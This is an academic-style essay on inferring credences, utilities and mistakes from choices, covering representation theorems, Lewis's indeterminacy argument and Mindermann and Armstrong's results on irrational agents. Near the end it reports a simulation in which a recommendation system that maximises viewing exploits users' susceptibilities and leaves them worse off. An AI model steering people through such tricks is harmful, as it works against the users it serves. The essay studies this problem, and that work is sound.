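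6. *Event richness.* If [b, X; w] ≻ [b, Z; w], there is some way to divide up all the possibilities into finitely many parts such that she would still prefer to bet on X after the addition of any one part to Z.

The theorem is that when all six conditions hold, there is exactly one probability function p such that p(X) ≥ p(Y) if and only if Ann judges X at least as likely as Y.

The proof also gives a procedure for finding p. Under the conditions, for any number n there are n events that Ann considers equally likely, exactly one of which will happen. The interpreter finds k, the largest number of these events that, taken together, Ann considers no more likely than rain. The fraction k/n approximates her credence in rain and approaches the exact value as n grows.

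Suppose the interpreter sets up a draw with 20 tickets. She checks that Ann doesn't care which ticket carries the prize, so Ann must consider the tickets equally likely. She then offers Ann a choice between £100 if it rains and £100 if ticket 7 is drawn. Ann is indifferent, so her credence in rain is 1/20, or 0.05. Ann overweights both chances by the same amount, so the error doesn't affect the comparison. Similarly, she will be indifferent between betting on a dry day and betting on any 19 tickets, so her credence in a dry day is 0.95. If Ann had preferred rain to one ticket but two tickets to rain, the interpreter would know only that her credence in rain was between 0.05 and 0.1, and could narrow the range by using 100 tickets.

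The conditions apply only to choices between bets with two possible outcomes, or between such a bet and getting one of its prizes for certain. Ann can therefore satisfy them and still be very irrational in other choices. She could make both of Allais's choices, or prefer the worse of Birnbaum and Navarrete's lotteries. She could also be unable to compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star, or two investment portfolios too complicated for her to think through.

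This makes it possible to give her useful advice. On Ramsey's method, the interpreter can measure someone's credences only if she already maximises expected utility, in which case she doesn't need to be told to. Neth describes an urn with red, yellow and black marbles, where Ann would rather win $1 on red than on black. She then has to choose between these options:

- $1 if the marble is red, $2 if it is yellow and nothing if it is black
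- $1 if the marble is black, $2 if it is yellow and nothing if it is red

The six conditions don't ensure that Ann will prefer the option that pays on red. But the interpreter knows that she thinks red is more likely than black, and can tell her that this option is better given her own beliefs and values.

The theorem still doesn't apply to some people. Someone who enjoys gambling may prefer a risky chance of a prize to the prize itself, which violates *certain prize*. Others may have no view about whether life on Mars is more likely than rain tomorrow, which violates *restricted ordering*. Daniel Ellsberg found preferences that violate *alternative prize*. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under *alternative prize*, adding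 yellow to both bets should not change which one they prefer. Neth accepts these limits because no probability function could represent the comparisons of someone who breaks these rules.

*Event richness* is a different sort of condition. It holds only if there are infinitely many possible states of the world, and it seems odd to say that nobody could have a credence if there were only finitely many. Savage defended it by pointing out that we could toss a coin so many times that any particular sequence of heads and tails would be too unlikely to change a comparison. Neth thinks the interpreter needs event richness to measure precise credences, but that rationality doesn't require it.

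A more important limit for Ann is that the theorem cannot represent someone who fails to see that two descriptions are equivalent. It treats an option as a list of what Ann gets in each possible state of the world, so contract C and bet A, which pay the same in every state, count as a single option. Suppose both sides of each choice paid £10, and Ann chose rain when offered plain bets but the dry side when offered the contracts. We would have to say that she prefers betting on rain to betting on dry weather and also prefers betting on dry weather to betting on rain.

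It also measures only credences. Suppose the interpreter knows that Ann's credence in rain is 0.05, and that she values a bet paying £100 if it rains as much as a sure £13. She may overweight small chances, or £13 may be worth only a twentieth as much to her as £100. If decision weights can explain her choices between sure sums and bets that pay £100 or nothing, some set of utilities can explain them equally well without overweighting. Bets with other prizes can distinguish the two explanations. If Ann overweights small chances and values every pound equally, a bet paying £50 if it rains is worth about £7 to her. If those utilities explain her choices instead, it is worth about £10.

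### Expected utility for simple gambles only

Elliott tries to measure utilities as well as credences by keeping the assumption that people maximise expected utility but applying it to far fewer choices. His theorem covers only outcomes and certain gambles with two outcomes. [o₁, P; o₂] is a gamble that yields o₁ if the claim P is true and o₂ if it is false. It belongs to the class if it meets these conditions:

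- The agent has utilities for o₁ and o₂, and credences in P and in not-P.
- o₁ ⇀ P and o₂ ⇀ not-P, where "⇀" means that the agent believes that the one implies the other.
- If P is possible, so is "o₁ and P", and if not-P is possible, so is "o₂ and not-P".

The outcomes have to imply the claims because an agent may value a prize differently depending on whether a claim is true. Suppose Ann would value £10 more on a wet day, because she would need a taxi. If she bets on rain and wins, her outcome is £10 on a wet day. Outcomes in Elliott's gambles specify the weather as well as the money, so the interpreter can give £10 on a wet day and £10 on a dry day different utilities.

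The main conditions on the agent's preferences are as follows. Here "~" means "exactly as good as", a prime marks an outcome just as good as the one without it, π and π′ are claims the agent gives a credence of ½, and P ⇋ Q means the agent believes that P and Q imply each other.

| Condition in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| She can compare everything in the class, and her preferences are transitive | x ≽ y or y ≽ x; if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
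| Half-chances are interchangeable, and swapping their prizes makes no difference | [o₁, π; o₂] ~ [o₂′, π′; o₁′] |
| A gamble is no better than its better outcome and no worse than its worse one | if o₁ ≽ o₂, then o₁ ≽ [o₁, P; o₂] ≽ o₂ |
| Every gamble is as good as some outcome or some half-chance gamble | [o₁, P; o₂] ~ o₃ or [o₁, P; o₂] ~ [o₄, π; o₅] |
| Every gamble on P with unequal outcomes lies the same fraction of the way from o₂ to o₁ | (U([o₁, P; o₂]) − U(o₂)) / (U(o₁) − U(o₂)) is constant for P |
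| She treats claims alike if she believes they are equivalent | if P ⇋ Q, then [o₁, P; o₂] ~ [o₁′, Q; o₂′] |

Elliott also needs enough gambles to make the comparisons, including a gamble with unequal outcomes on every claim, and several conditions that make gaps in value behave like gaps between numbers. Given all this, there are credences Cr and utilities U such that x ≽ y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y), and

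U([o₁, P; o₂]) = Cr(P) × U(o₁ and P) + Cr(not-P) × U(o₂ and not-P)

Only one set of credences fits the agent's choices, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Both results hold only once the interpreter has specified which claims and outcomes the agent has attitudes to, which the theorem does not help her find out.

An agent's credences in P and not-P must add up to 1, but her credences need not otherwise obey the laws of probability. In one of Elliott's examples, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in P but 0.25 in "P or Q". So on the morning of the contracts, the interpreter can give Ann a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.3 in the claim that C will pay, as long as Ann doesn't believe that the two are equivalent. The interpreter must already know something about Ann's beliefs to apply this condition, but can partly check it. If Ann did believe the two were equivalent,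 she would be indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if C pays.

Elliott thinks the least plausible condition is that every gamble on P should give the same fraction, since this requires extraordinary consistency. Without this condition, the interpreter can still find the smallest range that covers all the fractions. If one gamble on P lies halfway between its outcomes and another lies a quarter of the way, the range is ¼ to ½. Provided the agent comes close to maximising expected utility, this range limits what her credence is likely to be. Elliott does not take the range to be the credence itself.

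That proviso matters a great deal for Ann in the dry month. Suppose again that the interpreter knows her true utilities. A gamble that pays £100 if it rains suggests a credence in rain of 0.13, and one that pays £100 if it stays dry suggests 0.21 (1 − 0.79). Her actual credence, 0.05, is outside that range. Elliott assumes that the agent neither seeks nor avoids risk, and says that if she does either, we should ask what she would prefer if she did neither. But it is hard to see how the interpreter could find that out from Ann's choices.

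Elliott has good reason to look for expected utility in simple gambles rather than complicated ones. Allais's example needs a gamble with three outcomes, so it can't arise in Elliott's class of gambles. But limiting the number of outcomes doesn't help with Ann, who misjudges the weight of a small chance even when there are only two. Neth's comparison with the tickets is safer for measuring credences alone. Elliott's theorem is more useful for someone who weighs chances correctly but doesn't notice when two claims are equivalent.

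### Whether the numbers describe the agent's mind

These theorems show that certain credences fit someone's preferences, but Meacham and Weisberg object in *Rejecting Representationalism* that this does not show that she has those credences. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and then acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but keeps his old preferences. An interpreter who applied one of these theorems to Holmes would wrongly attribute his old credences to him.

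Other numbers may fit the same preferences. Meacham and Weisberg, for example, replace each credence p with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Ann's 0.05 for rain becomes about −0.95, and her 0.95 for a dry day becomes 18. The new numbers put events in the same order, so they predict the same choice whenever Ann can bet on either of two events for the same prize, even though they aren't probabilities. The ticket method gives a unique answer only because it is restricted to probability functions.

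Inferring what an agent believes and values from these numbers takes a further assumption, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that none will do. If we define credences as whatever numbers the theorem yields, then someone who breaks the conditions has no credences, and anyone who has them maximises expected utility by definition, so there is no point in advising anyone to do it. We could instead make the empirical claim that people's real credences and utilities are the ones in the theorem, but the evidence is against it. Many people will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. A weaker claim is that these would be our credences if our preferences met the conditions, but we have no evidence about people whose preferences do.

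Realists about credences can accept much of this. In Neth's terms, a realist holds that credences exist independently of preferences, and that the theorem describes conditions under which we can measure them. A Zen monk who was indifferent between all outcomes could still think rain likely, though nobody could discover this from his choices. Elliott also distinguishes being representable as having certain credences and utilities from actually having them. To infer the second from the first, he adds the premises that the agent actually chooses by the rule in the theorem, and that her real credences and utilities have the properties the theorem assumes. Both premises are claims about the agent's psychology and may be false.

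The objection is more damaging the more the interpreter has to assume. Ramsey's method requires her to assume that the amount Ann would stake rises in exact proportion to Ann's credence, and the experiments count against that. The ticket method requires her to assume only that Ann would rather have a prize on whichever of two events Ann thinks more likely. Meacham and Weisberg themselves accept as common sense that people tend to stake more on what they are more confident of, but they add that habit might decide the choice when two credences are close. An interpreter should therefore trust a clear preference for rain over one ticket in 20 more than a slight preference for 51 tickets in 1,000 over rain.

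Neth suggests a position between realism and its opposite, on which people's judgements that one thing is likelier than another are psychologically real and the numbers only represent them. Lyle Zynda had defended a similar view. Meacham and Weisberg object that it leaves out how much likelier one thing seems than another. We can easily choose between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but we might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The tickets partly answer this objection. Ann finds a dry day as likely as 19 tickets and rain only as likely as one, so her comparisons give some indication of how much likelier a dry day seems to her. But this works only for someone who has opinions about enough equally likely events.

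Even someone who satisfies all six of Neth's conditions can mislead the interpreter. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.05 and she maximises expected utility, but money is worth twice as much to her on a wet day. She will be indifferent between betting on rain and betting on two tickets out of 21, so the interpreter will infer that her credence is 2/21, or about 0.095. Her choices between such bets would not reveal the error. The interpreter might notice it if she knew that Ann needs taxis when it rains, or that Ann had just read a forecast giving a 5% chance of rain and normally trusts forecasts.

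## Separating beliefs, values and mistakes

The ticket method put Ann's credence in rain at 0.095 instead of 0.05 because money was worth twice as much to her on a wet day, and her choices between such bets could not have revealed the error. An interpreter meets difficulties like this whenever she tries to separate an agent's beliefs, values and mistakes. This separability problem has two parts: a difference in beliefs can look exactly like a difference in values, even in an agent that never makes a mistake, and a mistake can look exactly like a choice that the agent's values support.

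### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Suppose that on another morning Ann's credence in rain is 0.8 and every pound is worth one unit to her, whatever the weather. Bet A, which pays £10 if it rains, has an expected utility of 8 (0.8 × 10). Bet B, which pays £6 if it stays dry, has an expected utility of 1.2 (0.2 × 6). Now suppose instead that her credence in rain is only 0.5, but a pound is worth 1.6 units to her on a wet day and 0.4 on a dry one:

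- Bet A: 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 8
- Bet B: 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.2

The two descriptions also agree about every other bet on the weather, because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Economists call Ann's utility state-dependent if the value of a prize to her depends on which state of the world she receives it in.

The same can be done with other credences. Let p(s) be Ann's credence in a state s, and let u(s, x) be the utility of getting x in that state. Take any other probability function q that gives a positive probability to every state, and define

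v(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) / q(s)

Then q(s) × v(s, x) = p(s) × u(s, x) in every state, so every option has the same expected utility under both descriptions. As *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) concludes, no set of choices among bets on the states can identify the agent's beliefs.

Offering Ann more bets therefore won't help, and neither will knowing which bets she would take in other circumstances. The ticket method gives 0.8 on either description, because even on the second, a pound won in a draw is worth one unit to her on average (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4). Watching her change her mind doesn't help either. If a forecast halves the odds of rain, they go from 4:1 to 2:1 on the first description and from 1:1 to 1:2 on the second. But on the second description a pound is worth four times as much in the rain, so in both cases Ann gives a pound on a wet day twice the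 weight of a pound on a dry day.

In an example from *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), a wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the policy pays, her credence that it will pay is 0.1. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when the policy pays, her credence is about 0.05.

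The early solution was to assume that prizes are worth the same in every state, which is often reasonable for small sums of money. But Ann's choices fit a credence of 0.8 and a constant value for money even if her credence is really 0.5. Both papers propose using a proxy to get around this problem, but this approach requires more data than choices among bets on the original states.

### Lewis's argument

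Lewis gave a more general argument in 1983. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, works through it with numbers, to which we can attach a story. Consider three possibilities in which Ann sees, hears and does exactly the same things throughout her life, but her village has a different fate a century after her death. Here are three readings of her attitudes, with her credence in each possibility followed by its utility:

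| Fate of the village | First reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It floods | 0.1, utility 3 | 0.3, utility 7 | 0.3, utility 9 |
| Half of it floods | 0.2, utility 6 | 0.3, utility 7 | 0.2, utility 6 |
| It stays dry | 0.3, utility 9 | 0, utility 5 | 0.1, utility 3 |

The credences in each reading add up to 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 covers the possibilities in which her life goes differently. On the first reading, the average utility of the three possibilities is

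(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7

The second and third readings also give 7. All three therefore give the same expected utility for anything Ann could do, since her actions cannot favour one of these possibilities over another. New evidence will not help to distinguish the readings, because Ann receives the same evidence in all three possibilities. Yet on the first reading she hopes the village will survive and thinks it probably will, while on the third she hopes for a flood and thinks a flood is the most likely outcome.

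The argument assumes that Ann's basic values stay the same. If her fondness for the village grew with her confidence that it would survive, the readings might predict different choices later in her life. Elliott accepts this but doubts that people's values change systematically enough to remove the problem.

Lewis's solution was to restrict which combinations of belief and desire an interpreter may ascribe. The interpreter should prefer attitudes that are "reasonable for one who has lived the life that he has lived". A combination can never be the correct interpretation of anybody if a more reasonable one fits whenever it does. If Ann has lived happily in the village, Lewis's approach favours the first reading over the third.

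Lewis said little about what makes attitudes eligible, and Elliott notes that Lewis gave little argument that the restriction would rule out enough readings. It seems best at ruling out bizarre ones. It also helps interpret Ann's bets if she has just read a forecast giving an 80% chance of rain, since the reading with a credence of 0.5 implies that she distrusts the forecast and values money four times as much when it rains. Without the forecast, or if Ann needs a taxi when it rains, a credence somewhat below 0.8 could be just as reasonable.

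### Why representation theorems do not settle the matter

Some representation theorems yield only one set of credences, but they start from a whole ranking of options. Elliott argues that behaviour does not provide such a ranking, so the theorems don't show that Lewis was wrong. When Ann takes bet A, the interpreter learns that nothing else she could have done seemed better to her, but not how she ranks the other options, or even what she thinks her options are.

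The interpreter could try to learn more by asking what Ann would do if she had different evidence, as Lewis allowed. To find out how Ann ranks her third and fourth favourite options, the interpreter would need Ann to learn only that she will do one of those two. But evidence comes as sights and sounds, which carry other information. If Ann sees the bookmaker tear up the slip for bet A, she also learns something about the bookmaker, and may think less of all his bets.

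Alternatively, the interpreter could ask what Ann would do if she had fewer options. Elliott points out that people have a great many options in any realistic situation. Suppose Ann's only options were the ones she now ranks 83rd and 84th. If her beliefs stayed the same, it is hard to see why she would stop trying to do what she ranks first. If her beliefs changed to match, she would have discovered something extraordinary about the world, and she might no longer rank the two options as she does now. Elliott concludes that choices among fewer options reveal a person's actual preferences only when the restriction is minor.

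Most of the bets we have offered Ann seem to meet that condition. Raising the prize on bet B from £6 to £14 would hardly change her view of the world. But we have also assumed that she understands each offer as we describe it, which is a fact about her mind. An interpreter who relies on such facts can measure a credence, but can't show how behaviour alone determines everything Ann believes.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, go through the main theories and argue that each fails for at least one of three reasons. They assume there is a fact about what an agent, whom they call Karla, believes and wants, and that an interpreter has to deduce it from physical facts. The result is a trilemma:

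- **Underdetermination:** Karla's preferences fit several sets of credences that disagree about which claims are likelier.
- **Inapplicability:** the theory demands more of Karla's preferences than any real person's could satisfy.
- **Inaccessibility:** the theory uses facts about Karla that the interpreter cannot learn from physical facts.

Lewis and Davidson both relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which has the first problem. In this theory, an agent ranks claims by how much she would like to learn that they are true, and a claim that is bound to be true has a utility of zero. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask us to compare the claim that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career with the same claim about Copenhagen. With some numbers added, two readings of Karla might be as follows:

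| Reading | Snow in London and a successful career | Snow in Copenhagen and a successful career |
|---|---|---|
| First | credence 0.3, utility 2 | credence 0.4, utility 0.5 |
| Second | credence 0.6, utility 1 | credence 0.5, utility 0.4 |

In each column, credence times utility comes to the same on both readings (0.6 for London and 0.2 for Copenhagen). To get from the first reading to the second, we apply these formulas to every claim X, with k = 0.5:

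p′(X) = p(X) × (1 + k × u(X))

u′(X) = u(X) / (1 + k × u(X))

As long as 1 + k × u(X) is always positive, the new credences are still probabilities and Karla ranks every claim as before. But Copenhagen is more likely on the first reading and London on the second. The ambiguity would disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for Karla, since only k = 0 would then keep the expression positive. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are unlimited, and see no reason why having beliefs would require unlimited preferences.

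Davidson compared this sort of indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison seems wrong here because the two scales never disagree about which of two days is warmer. Appealing to naturalness doesn't help either, since neither set of credences is more natural than the other.

Savage's theory gives unique credences but requires more of an agent's preferences. Karla must have preferences among all possible ways of assigning consequences to states of the world, including acts with the same consequence in every state. If she thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she must be able to consider an act that would have the same consequence whether the meteorite struck or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. A later version needs only two such acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that is still too many. Elliott is more lenient, because such acts may well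 be possible for someone who distinguishes only two or three consequences.

James Joyce and Richard Bradley each add to Jeffrey's theory. Joyce adds facts about which claims Karla is more confident of, but those are among the facts the interpreter was trying to discover. Bradley adds preferences between conditional claims. For example, Karla might prefer learning "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter could offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no choice that would reveal how she ranks the two conditionals.

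They do not claim to have ruled out every possible theory, but they think it would be foolhardy to count on a better one. They do not examine Neth's ticket method, but it would probably not satisfy them either, since it can go wrong when utility is state-dependent and it takes for granted how Ann understands the bets.

The trilemma is most damaging to the project of deducing Karla's mind from physical facts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that someone who starts from those facts can't use Lewis's principle of charity to choose between the readings, because the interpreter doesn't know what Karla takes her evidence to be or what Karla believed before receiving it. Someone who already knows that Karla speaks English and reads the weather forecast could use the principle to choose.

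### Values and mistakes that fit the same choices

So far we have assumed that Ann chooses what is best by her own beliefs and values. Suppose that she doesn't always do so, and that she picks tea over coffee 90% of the time. A common model of noisy choice is

log-odds of choosing tea = β × (u(tea) − u(coffee))

where β measures how reliably she picks what she values more. At β = 0 she picks at random. Odds of 9 to 1 have a natural logarithm of about 2.2, so all of these fit:

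| β | u(tea) − u(coffee) | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | Ann likes tea much more, but picks rather unreliably |
| 2.2 | 1 | Ann likes tea somewhat more, and picks more reliably |
| −1 | −2.2 | Ann likes coffee more, and usually picks what she likes less |

More choices could separate the first two cases if we assume that an extra pound is always worth one unit to Ann and that β is the same for money as for drinks. She will then take £2 over £1 about 73% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. The third case, where β = −1, is harder to distinguish. Ann will take the £1 more often if she likes money, but she will take the £2 73% of the time if an extra pound is worth −1 unit to her. Reversing the sign of β and of every utility together never changes the choices the model predicts.

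The interpreter may also have to consider false beliefs. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), people explained an agent's choice of where to eat without being told what it wanted or whether its beliefs were accurate. The possible explanations were that it didn't know one donut store was open, that it wrongly believed the noodle shop was open, that it preferred the other donut store, or that its preferences changed over time in a way that defeated its own plans. People rated changing preferences below the other explanations. Changing preferences could explain the behaviour only if the agent's utilities fell within a narrow range.

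That narrow range is a reason to prefer the other explanations. But Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that considerations of this kind won't single out one explanation, however much behaviour we apply them to.

One approach divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner P. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent values. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour. It contains all the agent's good reasoning and all its mistakes, including those caused by false beliefs. The agent's policy π lists what it does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if P(R) = π.

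Mindermann and Armstrong then assume that the interpreter knows the agent's whole policy and how the world responds to every action, which she could never know in practice. She can already predict everything the agent will do, so she would learn nothing from observing it further.

Their first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Ann's choices are therefore compatible with her wanting money, hating money, or caring only about the number of pigeons in Trafalgar Square. If we assume nothing about how someone chooses, knowing what they do in every possible situation doesn't rule out any values.

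This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because a helper that cannot rule out any values has no safe way to proceed. The regret of a course of action is how much worse it is than the best available one, judged by given values. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Mindermann and Armstrong draw on, implies that whatever the helper does, there are some values by which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

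### Why simplicity does not help

The planner that ignores Ann's values looks contrived, and scientists normally deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then describe three pairs that no one would take seriously but that are very simple to construct from the policy:

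| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Produces Ann's behaviour whatever she values | 0 for everything | She values nothing, so none of her choices was right or wrong |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else | She wanted contract D, and never makes mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always picks the worst option |

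The proof that these pairs are simple starts from any compatible pair (P, R). A short program can apply P to R to get Ann's policy, and another can turn that policy into any of the three pairs above. Let c be the number of bits these steps add. Then each of the three pairs is at most c bits longer than any compatible pair, including the simplest one and the one we would consider right.

A similar argument applies to the tea drinker who likes coffee. For any planner P, let −P be the planner that does with any values what P would do with the opposite values. Then

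−P(−R) = P(R) = π

A short addition to a program for (P, R) turns it into one for (−P, −R), and vice versa, so the two programs differ in length by at most c bits. If we halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, we might still favour one pair over the other by a factor of up to 2^c, but the theorem gives us no reason to expect the favoured pair to be right.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of Ann is the shortest program, and in that language choosing the simplest account would give the correct one. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code. This restriction seems fair, because we would have to know the correct account already to design a language that favors it.

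They also argue that the account we would consider right is much more complex than the three absurd ones. It would have to include the size of each of Ann's biases in each situation. For example, experimenters have found that thinking about the last digits of their social security number affects how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The account would therefore contain a lot of information that Ann's behaviour does not.

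Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last claim but present it as a conjecture, so a very simple theory of human error might still exist. The result about opposite values would hold even then, because if the correct account were among the simplest, an account with the opposite values would be about as simple.

The theorems concern what an interpreter could never settle by observation alone. In practice, some attributions are easier than others. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) studies what can be inferred from the behaviour of agents built on language models. It contrasts wealth-driven agents, which consistently put resources first, with agents that help others, which may do so out of altruism, in the hope of a favour in return, or to build a coalition. The study treats motivations and "belief systems" as separate components, but its belief systems include good and neutral moral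 outlooks, which seem closer to values than to credences.

### Whether the division matters

One contributor to the online discussion *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* questions why we should choose between readings if they all predict the same behaviour, because the choice of representation doesn't change what the agent does. Another replies that the choice matters when someone plans to act on the agent's values.

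Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a case of this kind. A recommendation system picks one video a day for each of 150 users from a fresh set of 1,000. The chance that a user watches it to the end is

e^(−a² − b²)

where a is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and b is the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks the user is susceptible to. The two distances play exactly the same role in the formula. If we exchanged the labels, so that the "tricks" were what the user really enjoyed, the viewing figures would be the same.

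But the benefit to the user, 10 − 100a², depends only on the preferences. A system that had complete information about the users and picked videos to maximise viewing got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but the average benefit was about −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. A system that picked videos by the users' preferences got them to finish only about 46%, with an average benefit of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong could calculate these benefits because they had decided in advance which features were preferences. A real system that learned only from viewing records would not have that information.

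Similarly, a friend who wants to help Ann choose between C and D needs to know whether she likes something about D or has misread the small print, even if both explanations predict that she will take D again tomorrow.

### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, draws a stronger conclusion from the theorems. He thinks that "Ann prefers tea" expresses an interpretation of Ann, which we adopt for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. The idea resembles Dennett's intentional strategy, but Dennett aims to predict what Ann will do, whereas Armstrong aims to find out her preferences in order to satisfy them. The simplicity results suggest that an interpretation can be excellent for predicting Ann and useless for satisfying her preferences. For example, the interpretation that Ann wants to do exactly what she does predicts her actions perfectly,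 but implies that no advice could ever improve her choices.

Armstrong was answering a reader called Veedrac, who had objected that real people are physical things. The theorem shows that simplicity can't distinguish an abstract pair from its opposite, but simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and systematically fails to achieve them.

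Armstrong replies that the ordinary reading seems simpler to us because our goals and our ways of predicting other people evolved together, so we find it easy to predict others by imagining ourselves in their place. He calls this ability an empathy machine. People once used it on the weather too, and "Thor is angry" came to them more easily than a theory of electromagnetism, although the Thor explanation is far more complex. An artificial system without this ability could predict humans perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks this conclusion would not be wrong.

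This explains why the ordinary reading appeals to us, but it does not seem to answer Veedrac. A policy records what Ann does in each situation, but not how she does it. Someone who works out which drink she would enjoy most and then picks the other takes an extra step. That step might leave physical traces, which the theorem leaves out because it treats two agents with the same policy as the same.

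Physical evidence also needs interpreting. Suppose we find a state in Ann's brain that becomes active when she thinks of tea and makes her reach for it. We could call it a liking for tea, or an aversion to tea in a person who goes after the things she is averse to. Lewis would reject the second description, because on his view a desire for something is, roughly, a state that typically leads people to bring it about. That is a good reason, but it comes from our idea of what a desire is, not from observing Ann.

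So we can accept the theorems without denying that there are facts about preferences. If the meaning of "desire" rules out some readings, there may be a fact about what Ann wants that her behaviour alone does not settle. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take a similar position on beliefs. They assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes, and conclude that the interpreter has failed to find it.

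### Evidence from inside the agent

Elliott considers how much further we could get by looking inside Ann, in connection with Lewis's argument. Suppose we could find one physical state that plays the role of her credences and another that plays the role of her utilities. We could then ask what each would do in combination with something else. In the village example, the first and second readings both give an average utility of 7. But combining the credences from the first reading with the utilities from the second gives 6, and the reverse combination gives 4.5. The two readings therefore imply different things about how the two states would behave separately, and in principle this difference might show up in Ann's choices.

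This method does not distinguish the first reading from the third. The third has the same credences and utilities as the first, but in reverse order, so each part plays a matching role on both readings. Exchanging the utilities gives an average of 5 on either reading. We could know how all the parts of Ann's mind interact and still not know whether she hopes for a dry village or a flooded one. Elliott concludes that internal structure makes the underdetermination less radical but does not remove it.

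The method also requires an agent whose mind has separate parts of this kind. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz 2024) discusses the idea that our brains use explicit representations of value to make decisions. Recent work that applies reinforcement learning to decision-making suggests that we may represent both how good an action is as a means and how rewarding an outcome is in itself. If so, a scientist might be able to tell that Ann values a contract only for the money. Even then, those representations might not be her values.

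Similar disputes have begun about AI systems. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies the old indeterminacy argument to David Chalmers's proposal for a log of an AI system's beliefs and desires, and warns that there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to record. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) say that current methods of matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and want to base interpretation on behaviour. If they are right about the methods, internal evidence cannot yet settle the questions that behaviour leaves open.

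### Adding assumptions

People constantly attribute preferences and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, which concern what values are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern how to settle conflicts, such as that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes. They think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand.

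Interpreters often assume that the agent is noisily rational. In the tea example this means that β is positive, which rules out the reading on which Ann prefers coffee. But in this model, mistakes are random. If Ann takes D every time she sees the lists mixed up, an interpreter who uses the model will conclude that D is worth more to her. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman instead look for particular kinds of error, such as preferences that change over time and false beliefs, while inferring what the agent wants. That works better if the agent's actual errors are among those they look for.

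Other methods try to identify the beliefs separately. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour to interpret their feedback. An evaluator who approves of a piece of work may value what the system did, or may wrongly believe that it did something else. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, obtained both probabilities and decisions from language models on diagnosis problems and examined whether the two were consistent. To separate beliefs from values this way, we would have to assume that the probabilities a model states are the ones that guide its decisions.

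A few assumptions considerably narrow the possible interpretations of Ann's choices. Suppose her credence in rain is again 0.6, and she takes A over B but D over C. The interpreter might start by assuming that Ann really prefers what she picks when the choice is a one-line bet. This excludes two of the absurd readings, on which she values nothing or hates everything she does. It does not exclude the reading on which she wants exactly what she does, because on that reading she was right to take both A and D.

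To exclude that reading, the interpreter must assume something about Ann's values, for example that she cares only about what a contract pays and when, not how its terms are set out. Then C is worth as much to Ann as A, and D as much as B, so if her credence in rain stayed the same, taking D was a mistake. To put a number on that credence, the interpreter must also assume that money is worth the same to Ann whether or not it rains. Either assumption could be false, so the interpreter should look for evidence against both.

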